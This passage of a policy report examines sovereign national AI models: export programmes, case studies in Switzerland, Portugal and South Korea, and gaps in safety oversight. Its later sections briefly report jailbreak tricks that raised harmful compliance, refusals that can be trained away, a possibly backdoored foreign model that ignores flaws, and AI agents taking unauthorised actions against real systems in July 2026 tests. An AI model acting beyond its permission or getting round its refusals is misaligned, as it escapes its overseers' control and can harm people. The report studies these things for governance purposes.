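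The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), and named the first 33 consortia in November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). American diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of packages, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The packages that customers choose get priority in talks between governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with individual deals that don't include the whole package.

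The department named the consortia on November 16, the same day it announced the new chip licences. Together, the two policies could lead buyers to choose the official packages. For example, a Malaysian ministry that now faces a licence review might get its chips sooner through one of the 33 consortia.

It isn't clear how much the programme adds to normal trade. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could approve deals companies would have pursued anyway. The new option for single deals makes that more likely.

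The American packages also do not resolve many buyers' main worry. A partner country decides how to set up an AI system and what rules apply to its use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud services remain under American control. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), many countries want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. CNAS advises the US government to make access more predictable, but a chip rule that takes effect in three days makes it less predictable.

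### Beijing's companies give models away

Chinese companies compete with low prices and free weights. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which then had the same Intelligence Index score. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family by March.

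The Chinese state helps keep prices low. It subsidises access to existing models, and the governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or was forced into it by a shortage of chips. China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025 by one estimate, compared with at least $350 billion by four American companies. Another estimate for China is as high as $98 billion. Free weights suit a country short of chips because foreign users run the models on their own machines.

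Those machines usually have American chips, so a country can take its model from China and its hardware from the United States. The US government may try to stop this mixing. It launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in late 2025. China founded its own AI cooperation organisation, WAICO, with 28 other countries in July 2026. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US letter telling Pax Silica members that they could not also belong to WAICO, according to Haidar (2026), in *Experts*. The letter was addressed to 35 countries, but the US had still not sent it in early November. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups.

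### How far capability has moved

Teams in dozens of countries can now collect text from their own country, retrain an open model on it and run the result themselves. The ability to train a model from scratch has spread more slowly, to the teams behind 21 projects, and none of their models comes close to the best American and Chinese ones.

Data centres are spreading, but control over chips has barely changed. In the first half of 2026, 80 percent of new projects in the CNAS index focused on infrastructure, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. Most new government projects are therefore in the layer where governments depend most on the United States. Even the few places with working programmes for computing, models and data, such as India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, still have this dependence.

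Brookings (2026) considers full control of the AI supply chain infeasible for almost any country. Even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking machines made abroad. A more realistic aim is to make each dependence slower and more expensive for a supplier to exploit. Stored weights and locally run machines do that, and would keep working through a dispute lasting months. In a dispute lasting several years, a country would need new chips, which most governments would still have to get from American companies.

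## What models behind the frontier are used for

Much government work does not need the best AI model. One national model already translates documents for a Swiss canton, and in Portugal a university's adapted model has matched a commercial chatbot at answering questions about public services. But in both cases the government could probably have got similar results by running another developer's open-weight model on its own machines.

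### Translating confidential documents in Ticino

Ticino is one of two Swiss cantons where Italian is an official language, so its staff translate constantly between Italian, German and French, and sometimes into Romanian or Ukrainian. Many of the documents contain personal information, and staff must remove sensitive details by hand before using online translators such as DeepL. The canton's computer centre has therefore put AI chips in its own data centre and installed a translation tool built on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

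A local company, Artificialy, made the tool by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus on increasingly well-chosen translations, ending with human examples and feedback. It also ran the tests, which gave these scores:

| Model | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B before fine-tuning | 90 |
| Llama Scout (Meta) | 91.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 92 |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning | 94 |

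CNAS cites this as an example of a national model translating better than Llama Scout. The comparison is uneven because the small Apertus was fine-tuned for translation, while the Llama Scout tested appears to be Meta's standard version. Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus scored 1.4 points lower than Llama Scout. If Llama Scout had gained the same four points from fine-tuning, it would have scored 95.4. But the small Apertus is much cheaper to run, since Llama Scout has more than ten times as many parameters.

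Any open-weight model would keep the canton's documents private inside its own data centre, so the canton did not need a Swiss one for that. Artificialy's tool previously ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Apertus added a public record of its training data. Rudi Belotti of the computer centre says a public administration should use ethical software, and he wanted a model trained without proprietary text. That is a good reason to prefer a model trained from scratch, but it has little to do with how well the model translates.

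Apertus may also be a poor choice for the closely related task of finding personal data in text. *Swiss PII Detection* (2026), a small test on a personal blog, compared Apertus 8B with Llama 3.1 8B on Swiss text. Apertus raised no false alarms but missed 35 percent of the cases, while Llama missed none. A canton that wanted to remove names automatically before using DeepL would do better with Llama.

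### A chatbot for Portugal's public services

In January 2025 Portugal opened an online assistant, provided by a large technology company, for the more than 2,300 public services on its gov.pt website, from passports to pensions. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a competing assistant that they built at the University of Lisbon with the agency responsible for the site. They tested only one AI-based service.

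Their chatbot uses Gervásio 70B, which they made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 further on Portuguese text. When somebody asks a question, the software searches the website and the model checks whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the software gives the model up to three relevant pages to answer from. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about details it did not learn in training.

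The researchers wrote 146 questions, 21 of which the chatbot should decline to answer, and made a wordier version of each. Llama 3.3 then compared every answer with a reference answer and gave it a score from 0 to 5. These are some of the averages:

| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
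| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Mistral 24B alone | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The top two were nearly tied, and the judge may have slightly favoured Gervásio, which is an adapted version of the judge. The Lisbon chatbot also gave no useful answer to 6 percent of the questions it should have handled, because it misclassified them as unrelated to public services. But it refused 60 of 61 inappropriate requests, such as one for a dirty joke, and the commercial assistant refused all of them.

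The team fitted the model into about 48 gigabytes of chip memory by storing its weights at lower precision. They tested how many people it could serve on a machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips. With 100 people using it at once, 95 percent of them got 100 tokens, or a short paragraph, within about 30 seconds. With 500 people, the time rose to 89 seconds, which is too slow for a busy national service.

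Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but don't give a price. Ten frontier chips would cost $300,000–500,000 at the price implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a frontier cluster, and L40s cost less. A national agency could easily buy several such machines, though it would also need staff to keep them running.

The results are weaker evidence on whether Portugal needed its own model. Retrieval raised Gervásio's scores by 0.61 and 0.42 points, while the extra training in Portuguese raised Llama's by only 0.24 and 0.10. The team did not test plain Llama with retrieval, the comparison that would settle the question. If the Portuguese training helps as much with retrieval as without it, plain Llama with retrieval would have scored about 3.90 and 3.87. The actual gap between the two models with retrieval is probably smaller than this assumes, because the retrieved pages supply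 much of what Llama lacks.

A model's size mattered more than its country of origin. Even with retrieval, the small Gervásio model did worse than Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model did without it. A government that can afford to train only a small model may therefore get a better chatbot by using someone else's larger one.

### Downloads and actual users

Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of only about 70 outside deployments and just over 100 adapted versions, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Lavrovsky's list is surely incomplete, but one known deployment for every 57,000 downloads shows that download counts are a poor measure of use.

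For some users, Apertus's openness made up for its weaker performance. Singapore's SEA-LION, another national project, has used several base models for Southeast Asian languages. Its team chose to adapt Apertus because they could see exactly what data went into it. Researchers at EPFL have also used Apertus in a framework for medical models.

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions, and found that it lagged behind commercial models. Version 1.5 follows instructions better and more often admits that it lacks information, but it still falls short on Liip's top priority, that the sources support every part of an answer. Some of the errors came from the surrounding software, which in one case failed to find the latest population figure. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026.

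Translation suits Apertus better because the source text contains nearly everything the model needs and because its developers put much of their effort into languages. Artificialy is enthusiastic about Apertus for translation but says it trails other open-weight models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing and booking flights.

Latam-GPT is a clearer case of weak demand, with 891 downloads by July. Unlike Apertus, it has no small version that people can try on one inexpensive chip.

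### When a weaker model is enough for cyber defence

Using a model behind the frontier is riskier for protecting a power grid than for translation, because an attacker may have a better model. But much of the defender's work is routine. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting through activity logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code do not require a frontier model.

Most intruders also get in through familiar weaknesses, such as missing patches and default passwords. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used the company's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. They relied largely on open-source tools and broke into only a few of their targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI-run attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so an older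 model used to monitor logs could catch many of them.

Defenders also benefit because an attack often needs several flaws in a row, and fixing any one of them breaks the chain. Suppose an attack needs three flaws, and the defender's weaker model has found three-quarters of the flaws that the attacker's model can find. If the defender fixes them all and the remaining flaws are spread at random, only one chain in 64 still works. But the British agency put the cost of a full AI attack on a simulated company network at about £65, so 64 attempts would cost only about £4,200. The defender therefore still needs to notice the failed attempts.

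An attacker with a better model has the advantage when that model can exploit a flaw that the defender's model misses or rates as harmless. In the July tests described earlier, the best closed models fully exploited about half of the browser flaws, while Kimi K3 fully exploited none. A defender relying on Kimi K3 might patch such a flaw last. A defender whose model is eight months behind may also need eight months to find what the attacker can find today. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a trailing capability as a minimum that falls short of parity.

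Those tests somewhat overstate what most defenders lose by using an open-weight model. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. If a bank has no special access, a frontier model may refuse to attack even the bank's own network, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

How much a government needs its own model for finding security flaws also depends on the software it is protecting. The supplier of a common browser or operating system can use frontier models to find and repair flaws, so the government mainly has to install the patches quickly. Nobody abroad is likely to do this for a country's tax system or a power company's control software. A domestic model is most useful for software like this, and the defender can give it the source code, which an attacker usually lacks.

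### South Korea's public-sector security model

South Korea is building a security-focused AI model for its public sector. Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, reports that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced the plan on July 20. Developers would fine-tune existing Korean models on security data, and public bodies would start using the new model before the end of the year.

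Part of the reason is unequal access. According to 박 (2026), in *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, global security companies work with OpenAI and Anthropic to use their latest models, but Korean ones struggle to get the same terms. Public bodies also limit their use of foreign AI because they do not want to send sensitive data abroad. An open-weight model on a Korean server would solve that problem, no matter who trained it.

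The government offered 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months, worth 20–30 billion won (about $14–20 million), and set the final evaluation for July 2027 (방, *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*, 2026). In September, a consortium led by Naver Cloud beat one led by SK Telecom (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). This brought Naver back into a state AI programme eight months after the ministry disqualified it from the main competition.

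Naver's plan is more ambitious than Bae's. 장 (2026), in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, reports that Naver will use 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, to train a defensive model from scratch. The model is planned to have about 300 billion parameters and be ready by a review in February 2027, which is later than Bae's date. LG will build an attacking model from its EXAONE series to look for ways to break in, while Naver's model tries to detect and block its attacks. Both models will improve over repeated rounds. The state is supplying only about 6 percent of the chips.

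Data may be the consortium's greatest strength. It has collected 830 terabytes of raw security data, including records of how malicious programs behave. It also plans to train the models on the steps experts took to solve real problems, including their failed attempts, which are hard to find on the internet. This material could improve any model, including an adapted foreign one.

LG's target makes the case for building from Korean models look weak. LG wants to reach at least 80 percent of the score that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, gets on CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws. A Korean agency could already run GLM-5.3 on its own machines, and it would score 25 percent higher than a model that only just met LG's target.

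Trust is a better argument for also using a weaker Korean model. A Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 could have been trained to ignore certain flaws, and staff can check only the flaws it reports. The Korean model would help if it found some of what GLM-5.3 missed. For example, if GLM-5.3 found 100 flaws in a tax system and the Korean model found 80, with 70 in common, an agency using both would find 110. The ministry could measure this by running both models on the same government software.

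In *보안 특화 AI, 우리가 만들려는 것은 '모델'인가 '역량'인가* (2026), Kim Seung-joo, a security professor at Korea University, recommends combining models. Kim's example is Microsoft's MDASH, a system that divides security work among several models, including Microsoft's own security model, and can replace any of them when a better one appears. Kim wants a Korean model for state secrets and for times when foreign ones are unavailable, but questions whether it should get most of the chips and money. Kim also told 박 that a project aiming for world-class defence should not be limited to particular domestic models. Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 or an American open-weight model on the consortium's data would probably produce a stronger tool sooner.

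The main difficulty may be patching flaws rather than finding them. Lee Jong-hyuk, a science ministry official, said in October that what matters now is how quickly organisations patch the flaws already disclosed (류, 2026, *과기정통부 "AI가 찾는 취약점 급증…독자 보안 모델로 대응"*). Companies and other organisations reported 2,383 security breaches to Korea's internet security agency in 2025, up from 287 in 2017. The ministry has opened a centre to collect reports of flaws, share information and manage patches. Existing open-weight models can do much of that work, and Korea could start using them before Naver finishes its own.

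## Who oversees models built with public money

As part of South Korea's security project, LG is building a model that looks for ways to break into computer networks. Someone has to decide how to test such a model, who may have its weights and what to do if criminals get it. For most national models, the developer decides with little outside control. Few countries have binding rules for model developers, and the strictest rules apply only above training-compute thresholds that no released national model is known to have reached.

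### How more builders could help oversight

Public developers have less reason than companies to keep secrets. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists every dataset used for the Swiss model, and the developers released a copy of the model from each stage of its later training. Outsiders can therefore find out at which stage the model started or stopped refusing a dangerous request.

Outside researchers have already used this openness. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested Apertus 1.5 against attacks and examined how its developers had trained it. The paper noted that the published safety tests left out Romansh and Swiss German, although the training data included 46,078 samples in varieties of Romansh. With a closed American model, outsiders could test the answers but could not compare them with the training data.

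A government also has more power over a developer on its own territory. It can question the staff, inspect the machines and hold back the next payment. With a foreign model, the government can usually only regulate how people use it or try to block it. A country that has trained a large model also has people who know what can go wrong, and its regulator could hire some of them.

Funding contracts are probably the quickest way for a government to oversee the models it pays for, because they don't need a new law. South Korea made the teams in its competition publish their models' weights. It could have used the same contracts to require independent safety tests before the weights were published.

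### How more builders could make oversight harder

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all customers. LG could not do that with K-EXAONE 2.0, because anyone can download its weights and keep them. The Swiss team asks people to accept a usage policy before downloading Apertus 1.5, which also lets the team send them updates, but users can ignore the updates or pass the weights on. Open weights protect a ministry from losing its model in a political dispute, but they also prevent the developer from recalling a model that turns out to be dangerous.

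Governments may be reluctant to find fault with projects they have paid for. South Korea's science ministry runs the national competition and also administers the country's AI law. Other ministries are customers. The interior ministry has chosen LG's EXAONE 4.5 to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, according to LG AI Research, and the food and drug ministry uses the model to help review new medicines. In the EU, the European Commission helps award time on public supercomputers, and its AI Office supervises the most powerful models.

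There is no sign yet that either has been lenient with a model it supports. The Korean ministry disqualified Naver from the competition, but over a dispute about originality. It would be harder for the ministry to delay its own flagship model over a safety problem the public had not noticed.

Small teams also have few resources for safety work. The Swiss team fine-tuned Apertus 1.5 on 3.7 million conversations, including about 16,000 examples of refusing unsafe requests. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* notes that none of the 349,300 prompts used for reinforcement learning were about safety. A final stage used 8,354 English prompts to teach the 8-billion-parameter model to follow the project's published principles. The 70-billion-parameter model did not go through that stage. These numbers show where a public team with limited time puts its effort, but they don't prove that the models are unsafe,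 since a few good examples can teach a model a lot.

More builders would also complicate any agreement to slow down AI development. If the leading companies paused for a year, a national project eight months behind them would catch up before the pause ended, provided it kept up its pace. It would probably slow down too, because it learns from methods that others publish, and the US government could block chip sales to it. An agreement made today could leave out nearly all national projects, but it would have to include any with tens of thousands of new chips.

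Governments seldom weigh the risks of large cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI agents beyond human control when they decide to build models. Stanford FSI reports that participants at a June 2026 workshop saw dependence on foreign companies as the main concern in debates about sovereign AI. Many governments consider the other risks remote by comparison. The Fable 5 shutdown reinforced this view. The US government acted because of a possible security danger, but the reaction abroad was mostly about the American "kill switch".

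### What the law requires in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including South Korea, India, Brazil, Chile, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. It defines middle powers as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some control over how AI is used through their market, regional influence or rules.

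Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal specifically with general-purpose AI. They found 101 such documents and recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They noted who had to act and whether the provision was binding. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing on a subject. An AI model proposed many of the entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

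Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The other provisions are recommendations, plans or unpassed bills.

Binding rules on testing are rarer still. Only six of 136 provisions on the subject are binding, and most of the 136 let organisations assess their own systems. According to the research summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. That article tells companies offering "high-impact" AI to endeavour to have it certified beforehand, which is a weak duty at most. Outside the EU, developers clearly have no binding duty to report serious incidents.

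The 22 percent figure is only a rough guide to how strictly these places regulate AI. All 12 of Britain's binding provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to developers of general-purpose models. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also left out military AI and based their four subjects partly on EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete.

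They say the rules are weak because middle powers have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. That is true of Claude and Kimi, but not of Apertus or A.X K2. Governments have mostly written rules for users of foreign models, and have not added any for the developers they now support at home.

### Which models the thresholds cover

The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26. The table compares six models with these thresholds, using the estimates given earlier and, for Motif 3, the parameter and token counts on its model card.

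| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold | Share of the Californian and Korean thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B (Switzerland) | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% | 8% |
| Latam-GPT, including its Llama base | 6.4 × 10^24 | 64% | 6% |
| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% | 4% |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20% | 2% |
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | 9.9 × 10^23 | 10% | 1% |
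| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.7% |

LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is probably below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP too. It has 37 billion active parameters, so LG would have had to train it on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, three times as many as the Swiss team used for the first Apertus.

A developer whose model is above the EU threshold must test it against attacks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and accept investigations that can end in fines. A developer that offers a smaller general-purpose model in the EU mainly has to publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Commission can place a smaller model in the stricter category if it considers the model powerful enough.

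EUROPA, the model planned by an Italian-led consortium, may be the first European public project to test these rules. The consortium won enough computing time for roughly 10^25 FLOP, so a little extra training elsewhere could take the model over the threshold. The Commission would then supervise a model it had helped to fund. The planned EFAI laboratory will have enough computing time to pass both thresholds.

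### Who is responsible for an adapted model

A developer that adapts another developer's model may have no duties as a model developer under EU law. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat the adapter as the provider of a new model only if the adaptation used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Even then, the adapter is responsible only for its own changes.

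CENIA's further training of Latam-GPT used about 2 percent as much compute as Meta's original training, far below the one-third threshold. Meta would therefore still be the provider of the underlying model if a European university used Latam-GPT, even though Meta had no part in choosing the Latin American text or in the later fine-tuning.

The rule spares small teams from documenting work they did not do, but it could leave a gap in oversight when the base model is powerful. If a base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a ministry could use almost 10^25 FLOP to adapt it without taking over its provider's duties. That is more than the training compute of any model in the table. With far less, the ministry could train the model to find software flaws or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

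### South Korea's AI Basic Act

In the sample, only South Korea and the EU impose binding duties that depend on a model's properties. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. A decree issued in January 2026 limits these duties to models that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a serious enough risk.

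None of the national models in the table comes close to the first condition, but the government's planned frontier project might. If each of its 10,000 chips sustained 3,000 trillion operations a second, ten times the rate assumed earlier for older chips, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days. At the rate for older chips, they would need just over a year.

The duties would still not apply if the resulting model failed the second condition, which requires it to be state of the art. A vice minister has said that the project aims to come close to the best Chinese open models. If the ministry decided that this was not enough, the strictest part of the law would not apply to the most expensive model the Korean state had ever supported. The condition is a poor guide to risk, because a developer a year behind the leaders can still build a dangerous model.

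The law also exempts AI that is developed and used solely for defence or national security. Officials call the frontier model a national security asset, but they want companies to use it too, so the exemption should not cover it. The law has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision Schwab and colleagues found in South Korea is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In the summer, the government was consulting on a further notice for developers above the compute threshold, which might fill part of this gap.

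### The bills in Chile and Brazil

Latin American governments have mostly followed the EU in regulating AI according to the risk of each use. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, gives the example of Peru, whose law classifies AI used to hire or dismiss workers as high-risk and therefore requires human supervision, records and an explanation of how the system works. El Salvador passed an AI law in 2025.

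Chile's bill, before Congress since 2024, would add duties for the developers and users of high-risk AI. It contains four mandatory provisions on testing but none on reporting serious incidents. Under rules like these, a school that used Latam-GPT to answer questions about its timetable would have far fewer duties than an employer that used it to rank job applicants. CENIA, the model's developer, would also have some duties.

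The bill is unlikely to pass as it stands. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that the government in office since March 2026 has not supported it. One said universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the previous government's revised version of the bill at public hearings.

Brazil's AI bill has been pending for more than three years. It would require developers to assess risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. The bill leaves the reporting deadline to regulators, who have not yet set one. Brazil already has binding rules on AI in courts, elections and criminal law, but none requires developers to test general-purpose models.

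Andrea Saffie, a Santiago lawyer quoted by Deslandes, warns that European-style obligations can strain small companies and regulators with limited resources. The same concern applies to CENIA, which has a small budget. A short list of required tests, perhaps run by a shared regional team, would suit a project like CENIA's better than the full European procedure.

### What developers have published about safety

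Published safety work differs greatly from one model to the next.

| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities | Outside evaluators | Incident contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Questions on hazardous knowledge, and manual tests on weapons, cyberattacks and abuse | Independent parties with early access | Public page for reporting problems, set up for version 1.0 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | None on the model card, which gives two scores for handling harmful requests | None on the model card, but a government agency tested safety in the competition | Only a technical support address on the model card |
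| Motif 3 | Left to users for the base version | The same government agency | Not established |
| Latam-GPT | None published with the weights | None published with the weights | Not established |

The Swiss team went furthest with safety tests, although no Swiss law requires them. Anybody with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, so before release the team edited each candidate model to remove its tendency to refuse and tested how much help it could give with weapons, cyberattacks or child abuse. A single serious finding could block the release. Outside evaluators also received the edited versions. The team does not publish its criteria, because they might help wrongdoers, so readers cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

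Public test results for Apertus 1.5 show how little refusals can be relied on. The smaller model complied with only 1.3 percent of harmful requests made directly, but with 31.5 percent when testers used known tricks for getting around refusals. Xu and colleagues say that their main defence against misuse is the model's limited ability. That is a fair argument for Apertus 1.5, but it gets weaker as the models improve, and both sizes already do slightly better than their predecessors on questions about hazardous knowledge.

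LG's tests instead measure how often its model helps with harmful requests. The model card, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, reports 89.5 on ROK-FORTRESS, compared with 60.9 for the previous version and 47.6 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes the test as 1,235 tasks in Korean and English designed to elicit harmful help with weapons, terrorism, crime or sensitive information. A high score means the model seldom gives such help. This is useful for a ministry running the official version, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone trained away its refusals.

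SK Telecom describes its safety training in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A stronger model wrote sample answers to harmful and harmless requests, following one of 50 sets of written safety rules. Checks then removed dangerous details and unnecessary refusals. In the competition, a government agency tested all four Korean models on subjects that included safety, but the scores the ministry released combined safety with mathematics and Korean.

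Motif also published a base version of its model, *Motif 3 Base*, for other developers to build on. According to its model card, the base version has had no safety tuning, and users have to add their own. Releasing a base version is common and probably adds little risk, since refusals are easy to remove from a tuned model anyway, but it makes testing the model's underlying abilities more important.

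Adapted models need new tests even if the original developer did its work well. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would say whether they repeated safety tests after fine-tuning and compared the results with the base model's. CENIA built Latam-GPT on Meta's base model, not on the finished assistant, so it could not rely on the assistant's safety training. CENIA could fill much of the gap by running a few standard tests.

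Neither India nor the United Arab Emirates requires the developers of Sarvam, Falcon or K2 to run such tests. India publishes testing methods, but developers can ignore them.

### Safety institutes without the power to act

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up a public body, often called an AI safety institute, to evaluate AI. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the most experience, but it tests models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make companies change them.

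This weakness matters less for national models, because the government has leverage over the developer that the institute lacks. It could require the institute's approval before the last payment or the publication of the weights. Canada has taken a step in this direction by having Cohere agree to keep working with the national safety institute, but the conditions it announced don't cover what would happen if the institute found a serious problem.

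Governments can also oversee models through public purchasing. Guidelines from 2026 require Japanese public bodies to check a generative AI system before using it and again after a major update. A supplier can refuse the checks, but it then loses the contract. South Korea's ministries could demand the same of LG.

Institutes also have to run their own tests safely. In July 2026 the British institute reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems or people. A new institute with a small staff would do better to borrow methods and secure test environments from an established one than to build its own.

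### What the Paris Call and the United Nations ask

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

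France and Canada could give these promises more force at home by writing them into funding contracts. France could do this for EFAI before the laboratory starts work in 2027, and Canada could make them a condition of a later payment to Cohere. Neither country would need U.S. agreement or a new treaty.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Even if countries meet that deadline, South Korea's frontier project and EFAI should already be running by then. Governments that want the framework to cover their projects will have to plan for inspections now.

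Participants at Stanford FSI's workshop discussed a bargain in which the United States would give countries reliable access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. This would appeal most to governments that trust the United States to keep its side, but few do after the events of June.

### When the gaps start to matter

Some gaps in oversight already matter with today's models. A model that sorts 39,000 safety reports a day can cause harm by missing an urgent one, even if it can't provide information about weapons. Ministries that use national models should already be recording such failures and telling other users about them.

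The risk of deliberate misuse from a national model depends largely on how it compares with the best open-weight model. A criminal who can download Kimi K3 gains little from a weaker model, so the release of Apertus or Latam-GPT has probably added almost nothing to that risk. Serious testing becomes urgent when a national model comes close to the best open-weight model in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. That could happen even if the national project made no progress, if Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models.

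South Korea's security project may be the first to produce a model with dangerous hacking abilities, because LG is aiming for at least 80 percent of GLM-5.3's score at finding software flaws. A specialised model could reach that score with far less training compute than South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would not cover it. The government should have outsiders test the attacking model with its refusals removed, and keep the weights private unless the results are clearly harmless.

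Most national models still fail many long tasks, so AI agents that act without permission are a later concern for them. But the leading agents were already acting without permission in tests in July 2026. The best national models are at least eight months behind, so they could have similar abilities at some point in 2027. By then, any developer that receives public money should be able to show that it can stop its agents and that someone outside the project has confirmed this.
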